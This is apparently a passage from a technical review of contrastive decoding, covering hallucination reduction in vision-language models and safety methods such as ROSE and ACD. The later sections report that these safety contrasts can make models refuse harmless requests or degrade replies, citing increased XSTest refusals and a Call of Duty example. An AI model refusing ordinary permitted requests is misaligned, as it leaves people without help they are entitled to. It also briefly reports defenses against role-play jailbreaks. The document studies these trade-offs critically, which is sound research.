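The subtracted signal tracks what the model is inventing only weakly for ICD, and hardly at all for VCD. In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues repeated Yin and colleagues' tests and then examined what the subtraction does to individual answers inside LLaVA-1.5. A real correction for hallucination must lower "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. Accuracy can't show this selectivity, because a method can gain accuracy just by changing how often the model says "yes".

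### The yes-or-no margin

On a yes-or-no question, only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. In the normal pass this margin is

m = z(yes) − z(no)

and m' is the same gap in the disturbed pass. The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive. The added difference gives each answer the score z + λ(z − z'), so subtracting the "no" score from the "yes" score gives

margin after contrast = m + λ(m − m')

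The contrast contributes only the term λ(m − m'). At λ = 1, the usual setting for ICD and VCD, this term is m − m', here called the shift. A negative shift pushes the answer towards "no".

Suppose "yes" leads by 1.0 for an object that isn't in the picture, and the disturbing instruction raises that lead to 2.5. Subtracting the disturbed lead from the original gives a shift of −1.5, which changes the lead to −0.5, so the answer correctly becomes "no". For an object that is in the picture, "yes" might lead by 4.0 in both passes, so the shift is zero and the answer stays the same. ICD is designed for this pattern. If the shift were −1.5 in both cases, the contrast would only bias the model towards "no".

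### Reading the answer at every layer

Bendre and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. It answered "yes" to 3,710 of them. The object was present in 3,453 of these cases and absent in 257. A model can invent an object on this test only by saying "yes", so the researchers compared the shifts on the false "yes" answers with those on the true ones.

The researchers measured the margin throughout the model's processing, not only at the end. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model's last step turns the final hidden state into logits. A technique called the logit lens applies that step to an earlier hidden state, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The researchers took 33 readings for each pass. The last reading matched the model's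 actual answer on 99.98% of questions.

The earlier readings help catch a correction that is clear midway through the model but faint by the end. But a large shift at some layer wouldn't be enough to show that the signal tracks what the model is inventing, because the shift could be equally large for real and invented objects.

To measure selectivity, they used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the contrast pushed a randomly chosen false "yes" further towards "no" than a randomly chosen true "yes". A score of 0.5 means the contrast separates the two no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it always pushes the false answer further. The AUC depends only on the order of the shifts, so a method can score well even if its shifts are too small to change any answers.

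VCD's shift wasn't selective at any layer. It strengthened the false "yes" for the vast majority of invented objects.

A null result like this could also come from an insensitive test. To rule that out, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction that lowered "yes" more when a trained classifier judged the object more likely to be absent, and ran the same test on it. They also added small amounts of this correction to VCD's shift to find the weakest selectivity the test could detect.

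The model's hidden states contained far more information about the object's presence than the contrast used. A simple classifier trained on them separated true from false "yes" answers with an AUC of 0.99. That figure may be somewhat too high because POPE's three versions reuse the same present objects, so near-identical questions could have appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifier also needed the correct answers for training, which contrastive decoding doesn't.

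### ICD pushes the right way, but barely

ICD had an AUC of 0.639, meaning that when one invented object was compared with one real object, ICD pushed the invented one further towards "no" about 64% of the time. This is better than chance. Invented objects also moved further towards "no" on average, with a shift of −0.17 compared with −0.06 for real ones.

These shifts are tiny compared with the margins between the two answers. The median margin was 3.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% for the leading answer. A shift of −0.17 can turn "yes" into "no" only if "yes" had a probability below about 54%. Increasing λ wouldn't help in the typical case. The average shift would overcome a margin of 3.16 only if λ were about 19, and at β = 0.1 the plausibility constraint would already have removed the other answer.

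The signal is so weak because the disturbed pass still receives the full image, even though the instruction tells the model that it is a confused object detector. The disturbed pass's margins alone separated real from invented objects with an AUC of 0.940. Both passes therefore produce a strong preference for "yes" on real objects and a weaker one on invented objects, and subtracting one margin from the other removes most of this shared information.

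Suppose a real object has a margin of 6.00 in the normal pass and 6.06 in the disturbed pass, while an invented one has margins of 2.00 and 2.17. The normal margins differ by 4.00, which helps distinguish the real object from the invented one. The shifts (normal minus disturbed) are −0.06 and −0.17, so they differ by only 0.11.

In 2024, Huo and colleagues had similarly found that performance on yes-or-no questions didn't fall much when they gave models the disturbed inputs directly, without any contrast. They concluded that the correct token usually keeps the highest score in the disturbed pass, which leaves little for the contrast to add.

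### What happens to the answers

These small shifts lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions under greedy decoding. Based on the published accuracy and "yes" rates, ICD removed roughly 34 of about 260 false "yes" answers, but it also lost roughly 73 of about 3,450 true ones. A false "yes" was more likely to change than a true one, but accuracy fell because there were far more true ones.

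ICD tends to lower the share of "yes" answers, unlike VCD and SID, which mostly raise it. Bendre and colleagues compared ICD with greedy decoding in 18 combinations of model, image collection and POPE version, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ICD lowered the "yes" rate in 17 of them, by 1.0 to 2.3 points for LLaVA and by less than 0.7 points for Qwen.

ICD was more accurate than greedy decoding in only three of the 18, by at most 0.3 points. All three were with LLaVA, on the only three sets where it had answered "yes" to more than half the questions. Simply making "no" more likely would produce the same pattern, since that helps only where "yes" is too common.

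On the MSCOCO questions, LLaVA said "yes" too rarely, so ICD moved the answers in the wrong direction. Adding a constant to every margin in favour of "yes" therefore raised accuracy, while ICD slightly lowered it.

With sampling, ICD never beat the plausibility constraint used alone in the original study by Yin and colleagues. When Bendre and colleagues repeated the study, it did so in 12 of 27 comparisons, all with the two LLaVA models and none with Qwen. On average, ICD scored 0.1 points lower than the constraint alone.

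VCD and SID change many more answers from "no" to "yes", so the researchers could check how often those changes were right. With greedy decoding, LLaVA answered "no" to 5,287 of the MSCOCO questions and was wrong on 1,048 of them. The table shows what happened to these answers. The last row is the sham method that answers "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close.

| Method | Missed objects corrected | New hallucinations | Share of changes that were right |
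|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 338 | 290 | 53.8% |
| SID | 250 | 211 | 54.2% |
| "Yes" in close cases | 378 | 284 | 57.1% |

Changing "no" answers at random would be right only 19.8% of the time, so all three methods do much better than chance. But the differences between their percentages are within the margin of error, so the sham method matches the others without a second pass. It can do this because a close decision is already a sign that the model may be wrong.

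Bendre and colleagues also varied the mix of questions so that either a quarter or three quarters of the objects asked about were present. The apparent gains from VCD and SID changed with the mix. A method that made the model better at recognising objects should have helped with both mixes.

### Greedy decoding gives better captions

A shift between "yes" and "no" can't explain results on captions, because the model is choosing among thousands of words. But greedy decoding also produced fewer hallucinations than every contrastive method in Bendre and colleagues' caption tests, on all three models they tested (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B). The table gives the sentence-level CHAIR scores for LLaVA.

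| Decoding | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD with sampling | 57.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

VCD includes the plausibility constraint, so the fairest comparison is with the constraint alone. Adding the noisy image made the captions 3.8 points worse, which cancelled nearly all of the constraint's benefit.

Sampling may account for some of the gap between VCD and greedy decoding in this table. Yin and colleagues avoided that problem by using greedy decoding with and without the contrast, and VCD still raised LLaVA's score from 21.6% to 25.4%. These methods can also make captions worse. On NoCaps, a captioning test that includes many objects missing from MSCOCO, Bendre and colleagues found that VCD lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score from 106.5 to 85.0, and SID lowered it to 88.8.

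They also measured how the constraint changes longer text. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of distinct tokens the two shared by the number of distinct tokens in either. As β rose from 0 to 1, sampled answers became steadily more like the greedy answer. At the low thresholds researchers normally use, the constraint influenced VCD's wording more than the noisy image did.

### Which object words gain

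At each step of a caption, Bendre and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring tokens, picked out those that named objects and checked whether each object was in the picture. They then recorded z − z', the amount the contrast adds to a token's score at λ = 1. ICD raised the scores of 69.0% of the tokens that named invented objects, although it is supposed to suppress them.

This figure overstates the problem, because raising "fork" by 0.3 does no harm if "dog", which is in the picture, rises by 1.0 at the same step. The disturbing prefix may lower the raw scores of most object words, in which case subtracting the scores it produces would raise nearly all of those words.

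A comparison of real and invented objects at the same step avoids this problem. On 500 MSCOCO images, the researchers selected the steps where the top token named an object. They then worked out how much of the probability given to objects among the leading tokens went to objects in the picture:

share on real objects = probability on real objects ÷ (probability on real objects + probability on invented objects)

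For example, if "dog" has a probability of 0.50 and an absent "person" has 0.30, dog's share of their combined probability is 62.5%. A useful contrast should raise this share. Contrast had almost no effect on it, which is stronger evidence than the 69.0% figure that contrast doesn't pick out invented objects.

The researchers also replaced the disturbed pass with Gaussian noise, adding random values drawn from a bell curve to the normal logits. The CHAIR scores were similar to those of the contrastive methods. Noise contains no information about the image or the model's errors, so matching its CHAIR score isn't evidence that a method's disturbed pass contributes such information. The match doesn't prove that the disturbed pass is random, because two different changes can have the same effect on a single score.

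A confusing role may also make the disturbed pass refuse rather than hallucinate. Huo and colleagues found that models often refused to describe an image under such a prompt. Subtracting the disturbed pass's scores would then penalise the opening words of a refusal, which the normal pass was unlikely to write anyway. Later in the caption, both passes continue the same description, so the refusal matters less.

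### Results that point the other way

Bendre and colleagues don't include ICD in their main caption comparison. Huo and colleagues did test ICD on captions with greedy decoding, and their results are more favourable. They asked four models for detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images. The table gives CHAIR percentages, where lower is better.

| Model | Sentence level, greedy | Sentence level, ICD | Object level, greedy | Object level, ICD |
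|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.6 | 46.3 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Shikra | 47.1 | 47.3 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42.9 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

LLaVA-1.5's improvement of 2.2 points amounts to 11 captions out of 500, which could easily be chance, and the changes for Shikra and LLaVA-NeXT are smaller. With InstructBLIP, about 42 fewer captions contained an invented object, but invented objects made up a larger share of all object mentions. ICD may have made the captions shorter or concentrated the errors in fewer of them.

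The two teams also got opposite results for VCD. With greedy decoding, Huo and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level score from 49.6% to 46.8%, whereas Yin and colleagues found that it raised the score. Yin and colleagues' baseline was only 21.6%, so the two sets of captions must have differed a good deal, probably in length.

Another form of contrast does seem to help under greedy decoding. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) contrasts the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered a CHAIR score by 1.2 points and raised recall, the share of the objects in the image that the captions mention, by 1.8 points, so the improvement didn't come from mentioning fewer real objects. The improvement is small, but it suggests that ICD and VCD fail because of what they subtract, not because they use contrast.

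### The untested Q-Former

The layer-by-layer analysis covers one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and one benchmark, POPE with MSCOCO images. Bendre and colleagues did not test any models with a Q-Former, though Wang and colleagues had found that ICD helped those models most.

The explanation for the cancelled signal may not apply to InstructBLIP, because the prefix can change the image features. If those features were vaguer, the disturbed pass would be worse at telling real objects from absent ones, and less of the useful signal would cancel. That alone wouldn't make the contrast selective, since VCD's noisy image also removes visual information. For ICD to be selective, the altered features would also have to favour the particular objects the model was about to invent.

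Huo and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison available, on InstructBLIP with greedy decoding. The table gives the model's POPE accuracy, averaged over the three image collections.

| Questions | Greedy decoding | ICD with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.56 | 84.36 |
| Popular | 78.23 | 77.88 |
| Adversarial | 74.58 | 75.17 |

The average difference is almost zero. ICD's average gain over sampling on the same model was 4.9 points, so most of that gain seems to come from less random answers, even on a model whose Q-Former reads the instruction. However, Huo and colleagues were testing ICD as a rival to their own method and didn't vary where the prefix went. A layer-by-layer test of InstructBLIP, with the prefix only in the Q-Former, would show whether the altered image features make the shift more selective.

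## Can contrasting with a harmful system prompt make replies safer?

Contrasting with a harmful system prompt made some 2023 models' replies to harmful questions safer by up to 14 percentage points. It is less clear whether the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just became more likely to refuse. Zhong and colleagues posted their paper on the method, ROSE, in February 2024 and published it that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model further using people's preferences between replies. They considered RLHF expensive, unstable, and difficult to use to balance safety with helpfulness.

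### A safe prompt and three reversals

ROSE's two passes differ only in the system prompt. For the normal pass, Zhong and colleagues gave every model they tested the default system prompt of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The prompt tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful or illegal content.

The disturbed pass uses one of three reverse prompts. The first replaces the safe prompt's words with random ones, so it describes the assistant as a "pineapple-scented juggler". The second keeps the sentences but swaps the key words for their opposites, so "helpful" becomes "unhelpful". The third is hand-written and also tells the model that it must always answer, whatever morality or the law requires. The third prompt worked best in most cases, so it is the default.

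The order to always answer may explain part of its advantage. A model can obey an instruction to be unhelpful by refusing to answer. If the disturbed pass favours refusals, subtracting its scores makes a refusal less likely, which is the opposite of what ROSE is for.

### Ten models and eight benchmarks

The researchers tested ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Six were trained to follow instructions without RLHF: Alpaca, Vicuna and Chinese-Alpaca, each in two sizes. The other four, two sizes each of InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat, had gone through RLHF.

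Two of the six safety benchmarks are multiple-choice. SafetyBench has 11,435 questions in seven categories, in Chinese and English. CValues is a Chinese benchmark whose safety questions weren't public, so the researchers used its 1,712 questions about responsible behaviour instead. The other four require written replies: DangerousQA (200 questions), HarmfulQA (1,960), Do-Not-Answer (939) and XSTest, which has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. Two more benchmarks, MMLU and AlpacaEval, measured general ability.

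The baseline was greedy decoding with the safe system prompt, so any gain adds to what that prompt already achieves. ChatGPT judged the written replies.

### Results on written replies

The table gives the percentage of replies that ChatGPT judged safe or, for XSTest, the percentage of harmful questions refused.

| Benchmark | Alpaca-7B, normal | Alpaca-7B, ROSE | Alpaca-13B, normal | Alpaca-13B, ROSE |
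|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 69.0 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 75.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 76.5 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 85.5 |

The scores rose in all six comparisons. Alpaca-7B gained only 15 safe replies out of 200 on DangerousQA, and part of that could be chance. Alpaca-13B's gain on HarmfulQA, about 274 more safe replies with ROSE, is too large to be chance. Overall, ROSE removed between a quarter and a half of the failures that remained under the safe prompt.

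ChatGPT also compared the replies in pairs. It chose ROSE's replies more often than those from normal decoding for both sizes of Alpaca and Vicuna on all four sets of harmful questions.

Zhong and colleagues also found that ROSE beat two alternatives on Alpaca-7B. One used prompting alone to make the model correct itself, and the other subtracted the scores of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same instructions as Alpaca. On reasoning tasks, by contrast, O'Brien and Lewis had found that subtracting a small model's scores helped more than subtracting the large model's scores under a bad prompt. A small model makes many reasoning mistakes but isn't especially prone to harmful answers, whereas a harmful prompt directly makes a model more prone to them.

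### Results on multiple-choice questions

On CValues, ROSE helped the models without RLHF far more than the models with it. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

| Model | RLHF | Normal decoding | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No | 68.81 | 72.49 |
| Vicuna | No | 64.89 | 67.82 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | No | 80.37 | 84.22 |
| InternLM-chat | Yes | 85.28 | 85.92 |
| Qwen-chat | Yes | 89.19 | 89.25 |

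Qwen-chat's gain is a single question out of 1,712. (An appendix gives Vicuna's normal score as 80.37, which is the figure for Chinese-Alpaca here, so one of the two tables probably has a wrong label.)

All ten models improved on SafetyBench in both languages, mostly by about a point, so the same divide doesn't appear there. The largest gain came from InternLM-chat-7B, a model with RLHF, which rose from 73.3% to 77.0% in Chinese.

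The change in accuracy varied widely across SafetyBench's categories. In Chinese, Alpaca-13B's average rose from 63.1% to 64.3%, although its accuracy fell in five of the seven categories. Most of the rise came from questions about unfairness and bias, where accuracy rose from 52.5% to 63.2%. On questions about offensive language, it fell from 64.9% to 61.7%. Random guessing scores about 50% in both categories.

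Vicuna-13B had the opposite pattern in English, gaining 7.3 points on offensive language and losing 4.2 on unfairness. If the subtraction had made the models better at judging bias or offence, the gains should have been more consistent. A shift towards one answer could produce swings like these, as it did for Instructive Decoding (ID) and the image methods.

### General ability

ROSE raised accuracy on MMLU's exam questions only slightly, from 47.7% to 47.9% for Alpaca-7B and from 43.8% to 43.9% for Vicuna-7B. On AlpacaEval's 804 everyday requests, Alpaca's win rate rose from 37.27% to 43.23% and Vicuna's from 48.20% to 52.80%.

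Zhong and colleagues suggest that the harmful prompt also makes replies to ordinary requests worse, so subtracting the predictions made with it improves those replies. This is plausible because the prompt asks for unhelpful and false answers as well as harmful ones. ID lowered AlpacaEval scores in a later test, but its disturbed pass left out the user's instruction, while ROSE's keeps the whole request.

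In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on newer models. They compared replies written with ROSE against the same model's ordinary replies on AlpacaEval, where equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The ROSE replies won 2.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% on Gemma-2-9B.

The cause of this collapse is unclear. Another contrastive method did just as badly in the same test, so the way the researchers ran contrastive decoding may have caused it. But ROSE can't have produced only nonsense, because it gave substantive answers to more than 80% of the harmless questions in their other tests. Long replies may have been affected more than short ones.

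### Does the reverse prompt have to be harmful?

Subtracting a harmless system prompt can also raise the scores. All three reverse prompts, including the one about the juggler, improved Alpaca-7B's results on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

Subtracting a pass with no system prompt raised its CValues score from 68.81 to 71.42, about 70% of the full gain. As with ID, the subtraction probably amplifies the normal prompt's own effect. On SafetyBench, however, the same subtraction lowered accuracy while the reverse prompts raised it, so the wording of the prompt matters on some questions.

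The researchers also tested whether the exact wording of the harmful prompt mattered. They had ChatGPT rewrite it in eight ways and used each version with Vicuna-7B on CValues. Every version beat normal decoding, and their scores were similar.

The best λ was 0.5 for written replies and 0.7 for multiple choice. However, the researchers compared values of λ on the same CValues questions that they used for the main results, which may have slightly inflated those results.

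On CValues, the more damage a reverse prompt did on its own, the more it helped to subtract the predictions made with it. Zhong and colleagues' other results show that damage alone does not reliably predict the benefit. The harmful prompt lowered Alpaca-7B's score by 45 points on DangerousQA and by only 13.5 on XSTest's harmful questions. Yet subtracting the predictions made with that prompt raised the score by 7.5 points on DangerousQA and 11.5 on XSTest.

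Alpaca-7B already replied safely to 69% of the DangerousQA questions, so the fall to 24% came mostly from replies that ROSE had no need to correct. ROSE could improve only the other 31%, where the normal pass would have given a harmful reply. The overall fall in the score doesn't measure how strongly the disturbed pass favoured the harmful tokens in those replies.

### How reliable is the judge?

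The results on written replies depend heavily on one automatic judge, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). For DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, it labeled each reply only as harmful or not harmful, so an evasive or incoherent reply could count as a success.

For the paired comparisons, the judge had instructions to assess the models' "effectiveness in refusing to answer harmful questions". This favours refusals over other safe replies. Someone who asks about a dangerous drug combination might benefit from a warning and advice on getting help, but a judge following these instructions could prefer a flat refusal.

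To check the judge, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare both Alpaca models' replies to the DangerousQA questions, and it also preferred ROSE. They then had people compare Alpaca-7B's replies to the same questions, and the people's verdicts nearly matched those of the two automatic judges.

These checks make it unlikely that ROSE's advantage on DangerousQA is just a quirk of ChatGPT. They don't cover the other three sets of harmful questions. They also tested only paired comparisons, whereas the percentages in the table of written replies come from verdicts on single replies. The appendix doesn't report how many people took part or whether they knew which method had produced each reply.

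### Safer, or just more likely to refuse?

The safety scores for written replies are based only on harmful questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. XSTest's 250 harmless questions could have exposed this problem, because they test how often a model refuses without good reason. Zhong and colleagues list these questions among their test data, and their appendix includes instructions for ChatGPT to sort replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. But they report results only for the harmful questions.

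Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, argue that ROSE makes refusal more likely for every request, although they didn't test it. They give the example of a harmless video game question, "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" Suppose "Sure" leads "Sorry" by 1.0 points in the normal pass, and the harmful prompt, which demands an answer to everything, widens the lead to 2.5. Subtracting half of 2.5 from 1.0 puts "Sorry" ahead by 0.25, so the model refuses. If "Sure" had led by 4.0 in the normal pass, the model would refuse only if the lead under the harmful prompt exceeded 8.0. The risk is therefore greatest for harmless questions that the model was already unsure about.

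AlpacaEval can't rule this out, because few everyday requests resemble harmful ones. When Dang and colleagues measured refusals of harmless questions directly, ROSE increased them on two of the three models and reduced them on the third.

Contrast can make a model refuse more of the requests it should refuse while still accepting most others. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* tested system prompts that limit an assistant to certain topics. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.9% of off-topic requests. Contrasting positive and negative prompts raised this to 62.8%, while acceptance of on-topic requests fell only from 98.9% to 96.2%. Off-topic requests may be easier to recognise than harmful ones, but ROSE's original tests lack this kind of comparison between requests a model should refuse and requests it should accept.

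### Which objections to the image methods apply?

The objection about sampling doesn't apply to ROSE, which, unlike ICD, has no plausibility constraint. ROSE and its baseline both take the highest-scoring token, so ROSE's gains must come from changing which token ranks first.

The objection about a shift towards one answer does apply, and Zhong and colleagues did not try either of two simple controls for it. One is to add a fixed amount to the scores of words that begin a refusal, and then compare the results on harmful and harmless questions. This would resemble the sham methods that favoured "yes" on image questions. The other control is to use a stricter safe prompt.

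ROSE's harmful prompt changes a model's behaviour much more than ICD's confusing role does, so there is a larger difference between the passes to subtract. But this helps only if the difference is larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The original tests didn't measure this, so it remains an open question.

The lack of a plausibility constraint becomes a bigger problem as λ approaches 1. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested plain subtraction on Qwen2.5-7B. For the disturbed pass, it used a separate model without safety training and gave it an unsafe system prompt. As λ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of replies that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to nearly zero. At λ = 1, some replies may have counted as harmless only because they no longer made sense.

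### Models already trained for safety

ROSE has much less room to improve newer models' scores on the original benchmarks. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B each refused at least 199 of XSTest's 200 harmful questions without any special decoding. The older Alpaca-7B had refused 153 with a safe system prompt and 176 with ROSE.

Zhong and colleagues tested the four RLHF models mainly on multiple-choice questions, which measure whether a model can choose a responsible answer but not whether it will write one. They also report that ROSE helped two safety-trained models resist prompts designed to get around their training.

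ROSE may be more useful when further training has weakened a model's safety. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tests ROSE on Llama-3-8B after role-play training, which can make a model less safe. ROSE kept the model's safety close to its original level, but its role-playing ability improved only about half as much as with ordinary training and decoding.

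## Should the opposing prompts be learned, and what happens to helpfulness?

On models with little safety training, a safety contrast works better with learned prompts than with hand-written ones. The effect of learned prompts on helpfulness is less clear, and other safety contrasts have made models refuse more harmless requests or write worse replies. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed learning both prompts because ID and ROSE depend on hand-written wording. A revised version with further tests, *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference.

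### Training two soft prompts

A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a series of such vectors that training adjusts directly. The vectors don't have to match any real tokens, so people can't read a soft prompt, but the model processes it the same way as text.

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD) puts a "safeguarding" soft prompt in the normal pass and an "adversarial" one in the disturbed pass. Each starts as the vectors of a written prompt. For the safeguarding prompt, this is Llama 2's default system prompt, which ROSE also uses. For the adversarial prompt, it is text that describes the model as a "helpless, threatful and harmful assistant" and tells it to follow any instruction.

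For training data, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. A version of Llama 2 trained without safety examples then answered each instruction three times, once with the safe prompt, once with the harmful one and once with no system prompt. This produced 600 pairs of instructions and replies, and ChatGPT labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer.

Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the desired ones. The table gives the loss for each token of a reply, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

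| Reply in the training data | Safeguarding prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful instruction | −log p | −log(1 − p) |
| Answer to a harmful instruction | −log(1 − p) | −log p |
| Reply to a harmless instruction | −log p | −log p |

The loss −log p is about 0.1 when the token has a probability of 90% and 2.3 when it has 10%, so lowering it makes the reply more likely. Lowering −log(1 − p) makes the reply less likely. Training therefore makes the safeguarding prompt lead the model to refuse harmful instructions, and the adversarial prompt lead it to answer them. Training averages the loss within each row, adds the three rows with weights that allow for their different sizes, and changes only the prompt's vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. Learning the prompts takes less than three minutes per model.

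The last row is the same for both prompts, which could protect helpfulness. If both passes predict the same reply to a harmless instruction, subtracting half of one from the other doesn't change the order of the tokens. ROSE's harmful prompt lacks this safeguard because it is written to produce bad answers to everything. How well this works for ACD depends on whether the 100 harmless instructions include any that look harmful.

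### Results on harmful questions

ACD uses plain subtraction with λ at 0.5 and greedy decoding. Zhao and colleagues tested it on seven models, using 100 harmful questions from each of five datasets. The table gives the average percentage of replies that ChatGPT judged harmless. All four methods use a safe system prompt in the normal pass, and ACD's is learned.

| Model | Safe prompt only | ID, null | ID, opposite | ACD |
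|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

The null version of ID subtracts the model's predictions with no system prompt, and the opposite version subtracts its predictions with the hand-written harmful prompt. ROSE has no separate row, but the opposite version is nearly the same method, since it also contrasts a safe system prompt with a harmful one.

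Averaged over the seven models, the safe prompt scored 71.4% and ACD scored 92.4%. Subtracting a pass with no system prompt scored 85.4%, two thirds of the way from the safe prompt to ACD and slightly better than the 84.4% from subtracting the hand-written harmful prompt. As in the original ID tests, much of the gain came without any misleading instruction.

ACD helped least where models were already safe. Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct did about as well with ID as with ACD. Zhang and colleagues later tested two models trained with RLHF, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three of the question sets. Both models gave harmless replies to at least 98 of the 100 questions in each set with the safe prompt alone, and to all 100 with ACD.

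There was more room for improvement against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When the harmful questions came with a role-play jailbreak, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmless replies 21% of the time with the safe prompt and 75% with ACD. With a jailbreak that forbids the usual refusal words, ACD raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ACD with further training on safety examples. On three question sets, this training brought the uncensored Llama 2 to an average of 84%, compared with 95% for ACD. (A row labelled "ICD" in the same comparison refers to In-Context Defense, which puts examples of refusals in the prompt, and not to Instruction Contrastive Decoding.)

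### Which learned prompt matters

ACD changes both prompts at once, so we can't tell from its overall score which one helps. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried other pairs of prompts on the two uncensored models. The table gives the average percentage of harmless replies on three question sets.

| Normal pass | Disturbed pass | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safe prompt | No system prompt | 87.7 | 91.0 |
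| Written safe prompt | Written harmful prompt | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| Written safe prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| Learned safeguarding prompt | No system prompt | 79.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned safeguarding prompt | Written harmful prompt | 88.0 | 97.7 |
| Learned safeguarding prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| No system prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 17.3 | 17.3 |

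Learning only the adversarial prompt helped little. When the normal pass used the written safe prompt, subtracting scores from a pass with the learned adversarial prompt did no better than subtracting scores from a pass with no system prompt. For Llama 3, most of ACD's gain came from the learned safeguarding prompt. For Llama 2, neither learned prompt scored above 88% without the other, but together they reached almost 95%.

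The last row counts against the idea that the subtraction works by removing harmful text that a harmful prompt draws out. The adversarial prompt should draw out such text very well, yet subtracting its scores from those of a model with no system prompt left 83% of the replies harmful. Zhang and colleagues explain that both passes are unsafe, so they differ little. The subtraction evidently needs a safe prompt whose effect it can amplify.

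Zhao and colleagues found that ACD's learned safeguarding prompt gave safer replies than the handwritten safe prompt even without subtraction, so some of ACD's advantage over ID and ROSE comes from the better prompt.

### Did the models stay helpful?

ACD had little effect on general ability in small tests. Zhao and colleagues compared replies to 100 AlpacaEval requests with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. With ACD, the win rate stayed at 83% for the uncensored Llama 2, rose from 88% to 89% for the uncensored Llama 3 and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. On questions designed to invite common falsehoods, accuracy didn't change for the first two models and fell by two points for Guanaco. With only 100 questions per test, even the seven-point fall could be due to chance.

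The main experiments include no harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so they can't show whether ACD makes models refuse too much. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between safety and performance may be worse on some tasks.

ACD needs two passes for every token, as ID and ROSE do. It also requires feeding vectors directly into the model, which a chat window doesn't allow. Each model needs its own pair of prompts, although the same 600 training replies worked for both uncensored models.

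### Why models refuse harmless requests

Subtracting a harmful prompt's scores can make a model refuse harmless questions that it was already unsure about, such as the earlier one about killing someone in Call of Duty. Because the question contains the word "kill", the safe prompt narrows the lead of "Sure" over a refusal in the normal pass, while the harmful prompt widens that lead in the disturbed pass. Both changes make a refusal more likely after the subtraction.

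*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) measured ROSE's effect on safety and helpfulness while testing a rival method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROSE cut the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from over 20% to 1%, but it also raised refusals on XSTest's 250 harmless questions from 20 to 108. The model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates replies in longer conversations from 1 to 10, fell from 6.01 to 4.14.

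On Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusals of harmless questions barely changed in the same tests, rising from 35 to 36, but the MT-Bench score fell from 6.49 to 3.89 and most jailbreaks still worked. The contrast can therefore damage replies without making the model refuse more. This agrees with the very low AlpacaEval win rates that Dang and colleagues found for ROSE on newer models, but not with Zhong and colleagues' original results, where ROSE improved everyday replies.

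### Using contrast to reduce refusals

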